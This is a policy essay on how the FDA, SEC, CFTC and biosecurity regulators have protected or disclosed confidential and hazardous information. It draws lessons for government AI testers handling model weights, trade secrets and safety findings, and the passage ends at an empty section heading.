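On January 6, 2011, investigators from the health department's inspector general installed software on Liang's work computer to capture images of his screen. On January 18, it recorded him reading an internal document recommending approval of Viibryd, an antidepressant made by Clinical Data. Within minutes, accounts that he and his son controlled bought 4,875 shares, according to the Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*. The FDA announced the approval three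 days later, after the markets closed on a Friday. The share price rose more than 67% on Monday, and Liang sold everything in less than 15 minutes for a profit of about $380,000.

The FDA had given him a password, so password protection could not have stopped him. The agency also required him to report his investments and outside income every year, but he left out the trading. His 2010 form omitted about $1,040,000 that he had made the year before. Monitoring his computer worked very quickly, but it began four and a half years after he started trading.

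Liang mostly used information about what the FDA was going to do. Section 301(j) protects methods and processes, so it probably did not cover a pending approval, and prosecutors relied on securities law. An AI tester can create the same kind of secret. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model that Microsoft was about to launch, a CAISI employee could profit from knowing about it without copying any company documents. A confidentiality rule limited to what the developer submitted would not cover that finding.

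### The 2016 audit

GAO examined seven of the FDA's more than 80 computer systems and found 87 security weaknesses. It chose systems that held sensitive information, including companies' secrets, so the results don't represent the whole agency.

On the system that handled drug and biological product submissions, 4,534 users had uncontrolled permission to read the shared files, but only about 2,400 of them opened the files in a given month. The FDA replied that reviewers had to consult many companies' submissions to keep up with the volume. That is a reasonable argument for broad access, but it doesn't explain why the agency treated highly valuable submissions the same as ordinary ones. Another 143 permissions let administrators and staff change the files as well as read them, and the FDA could not see who had opened submissions on that server.

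The auditors also found more basic problems. Some file servers had not received security updates since 2009. A database server that held certificates for encrypting companies' submissions had three accounts with passwords more than five years old. The contractor that ran the FDA's public website had not separated the agency's network from those of its other customers. The FDA spent about 2% of its technology budget on security in 2015 (about $12 million of $585 million), while 23 large civilian agencies spent about 8%.

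The FDA did better on background checks, which were up to date for all 14 employees and contractors in GAO's sample. But Liang had been a trusted employee for a decade before his first known trades, so a check at hiring offers only limited protection.

GAO reported that in 2013 an intruder got into one of the FDA's internet applications and copied account information. The agency failed to keep some of the records that would have shown what the intruder did. Without such records, an agency can't tell a company whether its files are still secret. GAO reported no theft of a drug formula, but that is weak evidence that none occurred.

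The FDA acted quickly on much of the audit, carrying out 12 of the 15 general recommendations and 102 of the 166 technical ones by the time it responded publicly. GAO later confirmed that the agency had completed all 15 general ones.

GAO's way of publishing the audit would also suit an outside audit of CAISI or UK AISI. GAO told the public how many weaknesses it had found, what kinds they were and how the FDA responded. It put the 166 technical fixes in a separate report with limited distribution, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an intruder. Members of Congress and drug companies could see that the FDA had a serious problem without learning how to exploit it.

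### The theft of vaccine documents in Europe

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. It was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won't Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline'* reports that the attack lasted about two weeks, according to EMA's director. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents from their vaccine submission. EMA traced the breach to a single computer application and contacted the companies whose documents were accessed.

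In January, some of the documents appeared online. More than 40 megabytes of material also went to journalists and academics, Physician's Weekly reported. The material included internal emails about the quality of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which depends on intact strands of RNA. About 78% of the RNA was intact in clinical trial batches, compared with about 55% in proposed commercial batches. The EMA had filed two "major objections" with Pfizer, according to pharmaphorum's *Regulators questioned integrity of Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, leaked files show*. The share of intact RNA was back up to 70% to 75%, according to a later email, and the agency authorized the vaccine on December 21.

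The leaked files did not show how the company had satisfied the regulators. Someone who read only the earlier emails could easily conclude that the EMA had approved a defective vaccine. The hackers had also manipulated some correspondence in a way that the EMA warned could undermine trust in vaccines. The agency told the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that the individual emails were genuine but that the hackers had combined messages from different users and added titles. Serena Tinari nevertheless argued in her *BMJ* article, *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), that the files gave doctors a chance to think about quality control for a new kind of vaccine.

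A similar leak from an AI tester could do as much damage. Suppose a tester wrote in a May email that a model's biological safeguards were failing, and the developer fixed them in June. A thief who published only that email could cause a panic about a problem that no longer existed, or add a few words to make it look worse. The story would be hard to deny if the tester had published nothing of its own. A dated public summary of the problem and the fix would give people something to compare with the leak, but it would not make a stolen trade secret confidential again.

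### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For years, the agency did not publish these letters while an application was pending. On July 10, 2025, it put more than 200 of them in a public database. All were for products it had later approved, and most were already public in the approval files, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*.

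The FDA made a bigger change on September 4, when it published 89 letters about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It blacked out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal information, but left in the companies' names.

The FDA's best argument for publication was that companies had been giving the public a misleading account of its decisions. In a 2015 analysis, FDA researchers compared the agency's reasons for rejecting drugs with what the companies announced. According to the FDA, the companies left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency wanted a new clinical trial on safety or effectiveness, companies failed to mention it about 40% of the time. Publication would also help other drug makers avoid the same mistakes and give outsiders some way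 to check whether the FDA treats similar applications alike.

Lawyers for the industry objected that the FDA was breaking its own rules. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* quotes a regulation that the agency "will not publicly disclose the existence of an application" before it sends an approval letter. Companies often keep an application secret until approval is near, so a complete response letter with the formula blacked out could still reveal to a competitor what they were working on. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025) also points to the law against disclosing confidential commercial information, which had traditionally included these letters. The FDA cited an executive order on scientific transparency, but an executive order can't override that law.

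The law firm Sidley questioned whether the agency had redacted every secret, citing reports about its resources for the work. A reviewer who blacks out a formula may not realize that a competitor could work out part of it from an unredacted complaint about an impurity.

The FDA already publishes bad news about some unapproved products. When it denies approval for certain medical devices, its regulations require it to disclose that the application existed and publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information, according to the eCFR. The agency evidently thinks it can separate what it learned about a device from how the company makes it.

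The rejection letters support that view for findings about whether a product works, since a statement such as "The trial did not show a benefit" reveals nothing about how to make the drug. Complaints about manufacturing are harder to publish because they may describe the secret process. The letters also show that a redacted finding can protect trade secrets and still reveal other things a company wanted to keep private, such as that a product exists and when the company applied for approval. Whether that disclosure is acceptable depends partly on how long the agency waits to publish.

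An AI tester could report that a model helped with a certain class of cyberattack, or that its safeguards failed in four of ten attempts, without publishing the prompts. Such reports would be a useful check on developers' own accounts. The FDA's figures give some reason to doubt that companies will volunteer the worst findings, though drug makers trying to reassure investors may be more selective than AI developers publishing safety reports.

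Two differences make the FDA's approach harder for AI testers to copy. First, the FDA's redactions mainly protect companies and patients' privacy, while an AI tester must also consider what an attacker could learn. Attackers who hear that a universal jailbreak exists will know that searching for it is worth their time, so a tester may have to wait for a fix before reporting it. Second, a drug company can't sell its product in the United States without the FDA's approval, whereas AI testing is voluntary, and some developers might withdraw if the government began publishing its equivalent of rejection letters. CAISI could reduce that risk by agreeing with the developer before a test on what it will publish and when, and by giving the developer a short time to identify secrets but no power to block the findings.

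## Company filings and trading code at US financial regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate most financial trading in the United States. The SEC oversees stocks and bonds, and the CFTC oversees futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Both agencies handle information that a thief could profit from within hours, and in 2016 hackers did so with files from the SEC. That same year, trading firms were fighting a CFTC plan to inspect the source code of their automated trading programs. Their opposition is direct evidence of how companies respond when a regulator asks for their most valuable code.

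### Asking the SEC to keep a document secret

Under Rule 83 (17 CFR 200.83), a company that gives the SEC a sensitive document can ask the agency not to release it in response to FOIA requests. The procedure applies to documents that staff collect in examinations, inspections and investigations, according to the SEC (2017). LexBlog's *How to Seek Confidential Treatment for Materials Submitted in a Routine SEC Exam* (2026) recommends the procedure to investment advisers who want to protect trade secrets and client lists.

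According to eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act*, the company separates out the confidential pages and marks each one "Confidential Treatment Requested by", followed by its name and an identifying number. It submits the pages with a written request that lists the numbers. The SEC's FOIA office gets a copy of the request but not the pages, so there is one fewer copy that could leak. If an examiner asks for a record during an examination, the company must hand it over immediately and has 30 days to send the written request.

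The SEC does not rule on a company's confidentiality request until someone asks for the record. If staff then see no other reason to withhold it, they give the company 10 calendar days to defend its claim. The company must explain which FOIA exemption applies, how disclosure would hurt its business, what it has done to keep the information private and how easily a competitor could get it elsewhere. The SEC still asks about harm, although the Supreme Court removed the competitive harm test from Exemption 4 in 2019. If the company misses the deadline, the SEC may treat the claim as dropped. A company that loses can appeal to the agency's general counsel and then sue. A lawsuit normally stops the release until a judge decides.

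This arrangement saves a lot of work, since nobody requests most of what the SEC collects. But a company may get 10 days to explain why a nine-year-old file is still sensitive, perhaps after the people who wrote it have left. A company's request for confidentiality expires after 10 years unless the company renews it. If the company never made one, the SEC presumes it has given up its claim to confidentiality, though staff may still contact the company.

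CAISI could adopt a similar procedure for developers' trade secrets with little effort, but it would protect hazardous findings poorly. Unless another exemption applied, CAISI might have to release a method for defeating a model's safeguards if the developer didn't answer a letter within 10 days, and a developer that had withdrawn the model might not reply.

### Leaving secrets out of public filings

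Rule 83 covers documents that the company gives to the SEC without publishing them. Rule 24b-2 covers documents that the law requires a company to file publicly, such as an important contract with a supplier. *CorpFin issues guidance on confidential treatment applications* (Leisinger, 2019) explains that the company files a version without the secret passage and then applies in writing for permission to leave it out. According to the rule text published by ChanRobles, the application must identify the passage, analyze the FOIA exemption that covers it and justify how long it should stay secret.

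Since April 2019, companies have not needed to apply to the SEC for confidential treatment in most cases involving commercial agreements, according to Skadden (2024). The SEC let them black out a passage themselves if it was not material (important to investors) and publishing it would cause competitive harm. Some filings still required an application, including Schedule 13D, which investors use to disclose a large stake in a company (HSF Kramer's *SEC Issues Streamlined Guidance for Confidential Treatment Requests* (2020)).

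The materiality condition would be useful in AI testing. It prevents a company from redacting a fact that investors need, no matter how much that fact would help a competitor. A testing agreement could let a developer redact its training methods from a public report, but not a result that customers need to judge whether the model is safe to use. The published terms of CAISI's agreements include no such rule.

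### Examination records and the 2010 secrecy provision

In 2010, the SEC was responsible for examining more than 17,000 firms and other bodies. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, wrote that firms "not infrequently refused" to provide sensitive information because they feared it would become public. According to her letter, quoted by the Center for Effective Government, investment advisers routinely made examiners read their managers' personal trading records on paper instead of handing them over. Firms also held back trading algorithms and internal audit reports, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *SEC hurries to clarify new FOIA exemption amid uproar*. The SEC could have forced them to comply, but that takes time and makes the next examination less friendly.

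Schapiro (2010), in *Legislative Proposals to Address Concerns Over the SEC's New Confidentiality Provision*, explained why existing law did not reassure the firms. FOIA's Exemption 8 protects records related to examinations of "financial institutions", but no court had decided whether the term included newer kinds of regulated firms, such as credit rating agencies. FOIA exemptions also don't apply when a party to a private lawsuit subpoenas the SEC. A firm's secrets could therefore be disclosed in a lawsuit it wasn't part of, possibly to a competitor, and the SEC could object only on general grounds such as relevance and burden.

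Congress tried to solve both problems in July 2010 with section 929I of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Under the section, nobody could compel the SEC to disclose records it had obtained for "surveillance, risk assessments, or other regulatory and oversight activities". The SEC soon cited the section in rejecting a request from Fox Business Network, and journalists and open-government groups protested. Angela Canterbury of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the section unnecessary and too broad in *Testimony of POGO's Angela Canterbury before House Committee on Financial Services*. She doubted that its ambiguous wording could qualify it as a secrecy statute under Exemption 3, and pointed to bills that would strike the section and clarify Exemption 8 instead. If an agency can withhold its whole examination file, it could also hide evidence that it ignored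 a warning.

Schapiro issued guidance that forbade staff to use the section to protect the SEC or its employees. Staff would still have to produce documents in private lawsuits if a party showed a "substantial need" for them. But the guidance created no enforceable right, and a later chairman could have changed it.

Congress did not think this was enough. The Senate voted unanimously on September 21 to repeal the section, and President Obama signed the repeal in early October, less than three months after he signed Dodd-Frank. *Obama Signs Bill Eliminating New FOIA Exemption* (2010) reports that Schapiro thought the repeal would make examinations less efficient. The replacement treated every firm that the SEC regulates or examines as a "financial institution" under Exemption 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in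 Other Federal Laws* (2010). That ended the firms' uncertainty about FOIA but gave them no new protection from subpoenas in private lawsuits.

Even the narrower law allows much secrecy, because Exemption 8 covers the regulator's own examination reports as well as the firm's documents. In *Public Investors Arbitration v. SEC* (Justia), a group of investors' lawyers asked for records of how the SEC supervised an arbitration program run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC found 65 boxes of possibly relevant records and refused to release them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2014.

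An exemption like this would let AI testers withhold test scores, which Exemption 4 protects poorly, and software flaws, which it hardly protects at all. It would also let a tester hide a badly designed test. Congress could reduce that danger by writing Schapiro's ban on using the exemption to protect the agency itself into the statute, so that officials could not quietly drop it.

### The theft of unpublished earnings from EDGAR

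Public companies send their filings to the SEC through a system called EDGAR. Before an official filing, a company can send a test version to check that the system will accept it. In 2016, some of these test filings contained real earnings that the companies had not yet announced.

In a complaint filed in January 2019, the SEC alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around EDGAR's login controls and moved through the system. He and an associate used a server in Lithuania to take thousands of test filings, including earnings announcements, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. They passed the figures to traders, who had to act before the companies announced them. The SEC alleged that the group traded ahead of at least 157 earnings releases from May to October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per release. An FDA chemist who, unlike the hackers, had a password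 made a similar total by trading on drug approvals.

The SEC did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017, about 16 months after the trading began. Some officials had known about the breach in 2016 but did not at first connect it to possible illegal trading, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Overseas Traders Face Charges for Hacking SEC's Public Filings Site* (2019). Meanwhile, companies kept sending filings to the SEC without knowing that a thief had read some of them. An AI developer might likewise keep sending new safeguard designs to a tester through a system that had been breached.

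It is hard to judge how well the SEC's repairs work. When Jay Clayton, who became chairman in 2017, disclosed the breach, he said staff had promptly patched the software flaw after finding it. In 2019, he said the SEC was not immune to cybercrime despite its efforts to strengthen its defenses. In 2024, the agency adopted rules requiring everyone who files through EDGAR to log in with an individual account and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Those rules make stolen passwords less useful, but they would not necessarily stop someone who bypasses the login.

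Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Ieremenko and his associate, while the SEC sued nine defendants, including companies in Hong Kong and Belize. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the same people had appeared in a 2015 case over hacked news releases, which involved $30 million in illegal profits. Ieremenko was still at large in Ukraine when the SEC sued, according to Financial Planning's *SEC sues team of Eastern European hackers over EDGAR breach*. Two traders and a company that one of them controlled settled in November 2020 (SEC, *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case*, 2020).

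Stock trades leave records, so investigators could see who had bought or sold shares just before 157 announcements. A competitor that studied a stolen training recipe would leave no such trail. The theft also did harm only briefly. An earnings figure is worthless to a thief once the company publishes it, while model weights can stay valuable for a year or more.

Companies could have limited the damage by putting invented numbers in their test filings. AI developers can likewise test a transfer to a government system with dummy files before sending real ones.

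### The CFTC's proposal to inspect trading code

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes. Automated trading made the fall worse. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a coding error. The CFTC wanted to be able to find out what had gone wrong in such cases. In November 2015, its commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, usually called Regulation AT.

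The CFTC's proposal required each automated trading firm to keep a repository of its source code and record who changed the code, when and why. The firm had to maintain the repository under the CFTC's general record-keeping rule, which makes records "open to inspection by any representative" of the CFTC or the Justice Department. National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* called source code the "lifeblood" of a trading firm and objected to treating it like ordinary books and records. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) said that until then, the CFTC could obtain code in fewer situations and firms could often negotiate how the agency would hold it.

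Some commenters strongly supported the plan. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considered the code provisions the most important part of the rule. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) describes the group's argument that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Another commenter thought regulators had a duty to inspect code that had damaged or might damage the markets.

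Most of the industry objected. Firms warned that hackers could steal code from government servers, and some argued that inspection without a subpoena would violate the Constitution. Others doubted that the CFTC had the staff to understand what it collected. Several pointed out that code alone would not explain a trading problem, because an algorithm's behavior also depends on its settings and the market data it receives. They suggested that the agency would need log files, which record what the program did. The CFTC took this advice and added log files to the records that firms had to keep.

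Firms that licensed software from suppliers had a further problem, because the suppliers would not show them the code. The hedge fund association AIMA warned that suppliers might stop serving such firms. The FDA's master files address a similar problem by letting a supplier send its secrets directly to the regulator.

In June 2016, five trade groups for futures traders, hedge funds, derivatives dealers and asset managers argued in a joint letter that a leak could destroy the value of a firm's code (FIA, FIA PTG, MFA, ISDA and SIFMA AMG, 2016). They said that no conditions on access, including on-site review and tracking who read the code, would be enough without legal process. They wanted to keep the existing practice, under which a firm either produced its code voluntarily with agreed restrictions or received a subpoena in a formal investigation.

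### The 2016 revision and the 2020 withdrawal

The CFTC revised the proposal on November 4, 2016, by a vote of two to one. It said that commenters might have misunderstood its intent and that it had never wanted firms to hand over code routinely. Under the new version, about 120 firms would have to keep their code, records of changes and log files for five years. CFTC staff could see these records only with a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. The agency might then inspect the code at the firm's offices, take it on secure storage media or offline computers, or move it to a secure CFTC system.

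Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, noted that these security measures were possible but not required by the rule. He wanted the CFTC to commit to reviewing code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to returning it afterward. He listed recent breaches at other federal agencies, including one at a banking regulator where a departing employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives. He also thought foreign governments would copy the rule, which would weaken American objections to China's demands for source code.

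His list of breaches did not include EDGAR, because the SEC had not yet disclosed that breach. The alleged trading on stolen filings had continued into the month before the CFTC's vote. Comments on the revised rule closed in May 2017, four months before the SEC's disclosure, so firms could not cite the most relevant example when they argued about the safety of government servers.

Giancarlo's main objection was that a firm can contest a subpoena's scope or timing before a federal judge, but the revised rule gave it no similar chance to contest a special call. He argued that the new procedure would not save time, because both methods needed a vote of the commissioners. The CFTC's oversight staff could also have passed the code to the agency's enforcement lawyers, who would otherwise need a subpoena.

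The CFTC replied that subpoenas are usually for investigating suspected violations, while its oversight staff might need to understand a market disruption where no one is suspected of wrongdoing. This distinction seems fair, and it applies even more clearly to AI testers, who examine a model before anything has gone wrong. But it doesn't explain why a firm under no suspicion should have fewer chances to object than one that may have broken the law.

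The revision did not satisfy the industry. FIA, the futures industry's main trade group, still insisted on a subpoena and said technology companies outside finance agreed, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. Two hedge fund associations, MFA and AIMA, asked the CFTC to abandon the rule and require better risk controls instead. *CFTC's Quintenz resets RegAT, kills source code rule* (Aelbrecht, 2017) reported that Commissioner Brian Quintenz had turned against the code provision by October 2017.

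The CFTC voted three to two in the summer of 2020 to withdraw both versions. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency decided not to pursue any proposal that would compel firms to reveal their source code without a subpoena. Quintenz called the original plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, though no court ruled on it. In its place, the agency proposed three short principles that required exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading and to report significant ones.

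Two commissioners dissented from the withdrawal. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its risk controls were worth keeping. Rostin Behnam complained that the new principles took up only three sentences and required nothing new of exchanges.

The dispute over code was one reason the rule failed. The industry also opposed the rule's registration requirements and detailed risk controls, and the CFTC's membership had changed since 2016. But Heath Tarbert, the chairman in 2020, called the demand for code without a subpoena the most problematic part.

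### How far the comparison with model weights goes

The trading firms cared about who set the terms of access at least as much as about computer security. They accepted, or at least did not oppose, a duty to preserve their code. They were willing to show it to the CFTC under agreed restrictions, but refused to let the agency decide alone when and how to take it. AI developers have so far behaved similarly, with OpenAI and Anthropic giving government testers unreleased safeguards under voluntary agreements. A tester that wanted more access might start by seeking a rule that developers preserve models and logs after a serious incident, and leave the terms of inspection to negotiation or a judge.

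The industry's letters were also bargaining positions. The CFTC never offered a binding promise to inspect code only on the owner's premises, so nobody knows how many firms would have accepted one. The five groups said they would refuse, but they had good reason to say so while the rule could still change.

On-site inspection protects model weights much better than it protects trading code, provided that the visitor can't copy the files. A skilled reader can learn a trading strategy from the code and remember it, so even a supervised visit to a locked room could expose it. No one can memorize billions of weights, and reading them would reveal very little about how the model works. A developer's training recipe or safeguard design is more like trading code, because a visiting expert could remember it.

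Stolen model weights are more dangerous than stolen trading code. To use a firm's trading code, a thief would still need capital, market data and fast connections to the exchanges, and the strategy might stop working once others used it. But a thief could run a model's weights on rented computers and use them against people who had never dealt with the developer.

AI testers also have less need than financial regulators to hold the secret. Trading Technologies, a software supplier, told the CFTC that the agency could understand how a trading system worked without seeing the source code, and that tests should focus on what the system did. Regulators who wanted to explain a past crash had some reason to disagree. An AI tester can learn a lot by sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers, and can ask for tools that measure the model's internal activity there. A tester who demanded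 a copy of the weights would need to give a specific reason why those methods were not enough.

The European Commission can fine developers that refuse access, and it may be the first regulator to make such a demand. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, which addresses part of the trading firms' objection to the special call. But the rules do not require the Commission to inspect the weights on the developer's premises, a requirement Giancarlo would have wanted in writing.

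## The bird flu papers of 2011-12 and the secrecy law for dangerous pathogens

Unlike the drug makers and trading firms, which wanted the government to keep their secrets, two groups of scientists in the fall of 2011 wanted to publish their findings. This was a problem for US officials because the bird flu findings might help someone start a pandemic.

The findings concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use in place of humans. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the work but did not learn how sensitive the results were until the scientists sent their papers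 to *Science* and *Nature*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

### The advice to leave out the details

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts, what to do. On October 12, eight members received the papers by courier, with instructions to protect and then destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks.

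The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this advice on December 20. In a January article, the board members called the possible harm "of unusually high magnitude" and their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints both statements. The advice was not binding, but both research groups reluctantly accepted it, and the journals held the papers back.

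The board also wanted the full details to reach people who could use them, such as health officials watching for similar changes in wild viruses. The government promised to set up a secure system for sharing them with people who had a legitimate need to know, but it never did so for these papers.

### Why nobody built the need-to-know system

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security and agreed that redaction would not work in this case. Health laboratories around the world would need the details, and nobody had a practical way to share them confidentially. Some participants added that an expert could work out the missing parts, because the methods were not new.

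The WHO also worried that countries with H5N1 outbreaks might stop sending virus samples if the United States withheld the results of research on them. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO member states had agreed to share flu virus samples in return for some of the benefits from such research.

Export controls made things worse. These laws restrict sending certain technology abroad, including information about dangerous pathogens, but normally exempt basic research that scientists share openly. The two groups lost this exemption when they agreed to limit access to their papers. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a story by the public broadcaster NPR, reports that the US and Dutch governments had to issue special licenses before foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers, and that the experts had to return their printed copies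 afterward. Ignoring the board and publishing at once would have avoided most of this trouble.

Harris (2016), a biosecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, views export licenses more favorably. She points out that officials can approve an application, and that licensing gives them an orderly legal process for deciding who may see sensitive details. But the controls don't apply when one American passes information to another inside the United States, so they would do nothing to stop a domestic attacker.

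FOIA's role is harder to establish. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had blamed "various legal and security impediments" for the lack of a sharing system. Neither the board's findings nor the WHO's report lists FOIA among them. FOIA would still have been a problem for any system run by a federal agency. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that FOIA applies to unclassified information the government holds, even if the government doesn't own it. The exemption for confidential commercial information fits academic virology poorly. Classifying the papers might have kept them from people filing FOIA requests, but also from most of the foreign health officials who needed them.

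The government could have avoided FOIA by leaving the full texts with someone else, but *Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 that they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later told the National Academies that he thought such a system was impractical. He raised questions the government had not answered when it promised the system: who would hold the data, who would decide which people could see it and by what criteria, and how a university laboratory that received it could keep it confidential.

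### The reversed vote of March 2012

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. It also heard from the authors and received a classified security briefing. This time the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because neither virus appeared to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the information could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters, looking at the same data, thought Fouchier's virus did spread through the air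 and was apparently as dangerous as natural H5N1, so the paper would directly help an attacker. They also doubted the benefits, because existing monitoring could not detect such a virus before it spread, and watching for these mutations might distract from more important ones.

The lack of a sharing system probably affected the board's vote. The NPR story calls it one big reason the board favored full publication, since the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The members also had new scientific information, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the board did not explain how much weight it gave each factor. The majority and the dissenters both called for a secure way to share such findings in future.

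One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH that its staff had planned the meeting to produce this outcome, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. His letter leaked in April. CIDRAP News, which his own research center publishes, described his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also objected that nobody from front-line virus control spoke about whether the data would help with that work. He called the security briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. Two other dissenters, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, thought his points deserved serious attention, according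 to CIDRAP News and CTV News.

Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected the charge. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarizes her reply. She said NIH had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the Agriculture Department and the WHO had represented virus control, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She added that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality.

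Patterson's reply deals fairly well with the complaint about the agenda, but not with the structural problem. NIH had funded the research and also funded and staffed the board. Harris considers this a conflict of interest, and she finds similar ones among the researchers, their universities and the journal editors, who all benefit from publication. These conflicts don't show that the majority was wrong, but its decision would have been easier to trust if a body with no stake in the research had organized the meeting.

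*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. The Dutch government had at first refused to let Fouchier send the revised paper to the journal, so he applied for and got an export license. In April, the US government had rewritten the board's charter and removed its power to review specific experiments of this kind.

### The registration law for dangerous pathogens

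H5N1 was already on a government list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The United States began regulating transfers of these agents in 1996, after a man with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a supplier. In 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous fall, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possesses the agents.

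Laboratories must register with the government, allow inspections by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department, and promptly report any theft or loss. They may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and they must send those people's names to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's staff check the names against criminal, immigration and national security databases. Someone who is refused access can ask for a review.

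Congress also restricted what the public can learn. Under subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. 262a), federal agencies may not release the following in response to a FOIA request:

- registration and transfer documents, and information from them that reveals who has which agent or where
- the national database of registered laboratories, and similar compilations that reveal details of particular sites
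- the security measures at a particular site or for a particular transfer
- any notice that an agent has escaped, or that someone has lost or stolen it
- the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency decides that releasing them would endanger public health or safety

This protection differs from trade-secret law in several ways. It does not depend on commercial value, and a laboratory can't waive it. It covers documents the government wrote itself, such as inspection reports, which Exemption 4 often does not. It also stays with the information when one of the listed departments passes it to another federal agency. Subsection (h) has no expiry date, unlike a company's request for confidentiality at the FDA or the SEC. However, the same statute requires the government to review its list of pathogens every two years.

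Agencies can't use the law to withhold anything from Congress, and it leaves general security policies and summary statistics open to the public. It protects the location of a pathogen but not research results, so it would not have kept secret the two H5N1 papers, which described how to make the virus.

### The criticism that the law hid accidents

In May 2015, *USA Today* published an investigation headlined "Universities, Feds Fight to Keep Lab Failings Secret". The National Academies cite it as an example of journalists using FOIA to get safety records from agencies. Serious safety lapses at federal laboratories the year before had led the government to pause funding for some of the riskiest virus research.

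The wording of the statute gives critics a good case. An agency can withhold the identifying parts of an inspection report only if it finds that releasing them would be dangerous, but it must withhold every notice of an escape, even an old one about a laboratory that has since closed. The rule also covers federal agencies that have registered laboratories, so the government can keep its own accidents secret under a law meant to stop terrorists. Inspection reports are more open, but if the laboratory's name is withheld, an outsider can't tell whether the same laboratory fails every year or whether the inspectors ever acted.

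The security argument for the law is that an accident notice can reveal which laboratory holds which pathogen, and so help a thief choose a target. That is a good reason to remove names, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole notice.

In June 2016, the CDC and the Agriculture Department partly answered the critics by publishing their first annual report on the program. According to Harris, it listed 201 potential releases in 2015, of which 199 involved possible exposure of laboratory workers. The laboratories offered medical checks or treatment to 908 people. Nobody fell ill or died, and no agent spread outside a laboratory. These results are fairly reassuring, but they don't show whether the accidents were spread evenly or happened mostly at a few badly run sites. The statute had allowed the release of summary statistics since 2002, so the agencies could have published such totals much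 earlier.

### What a rule for hazardous AI findings would need

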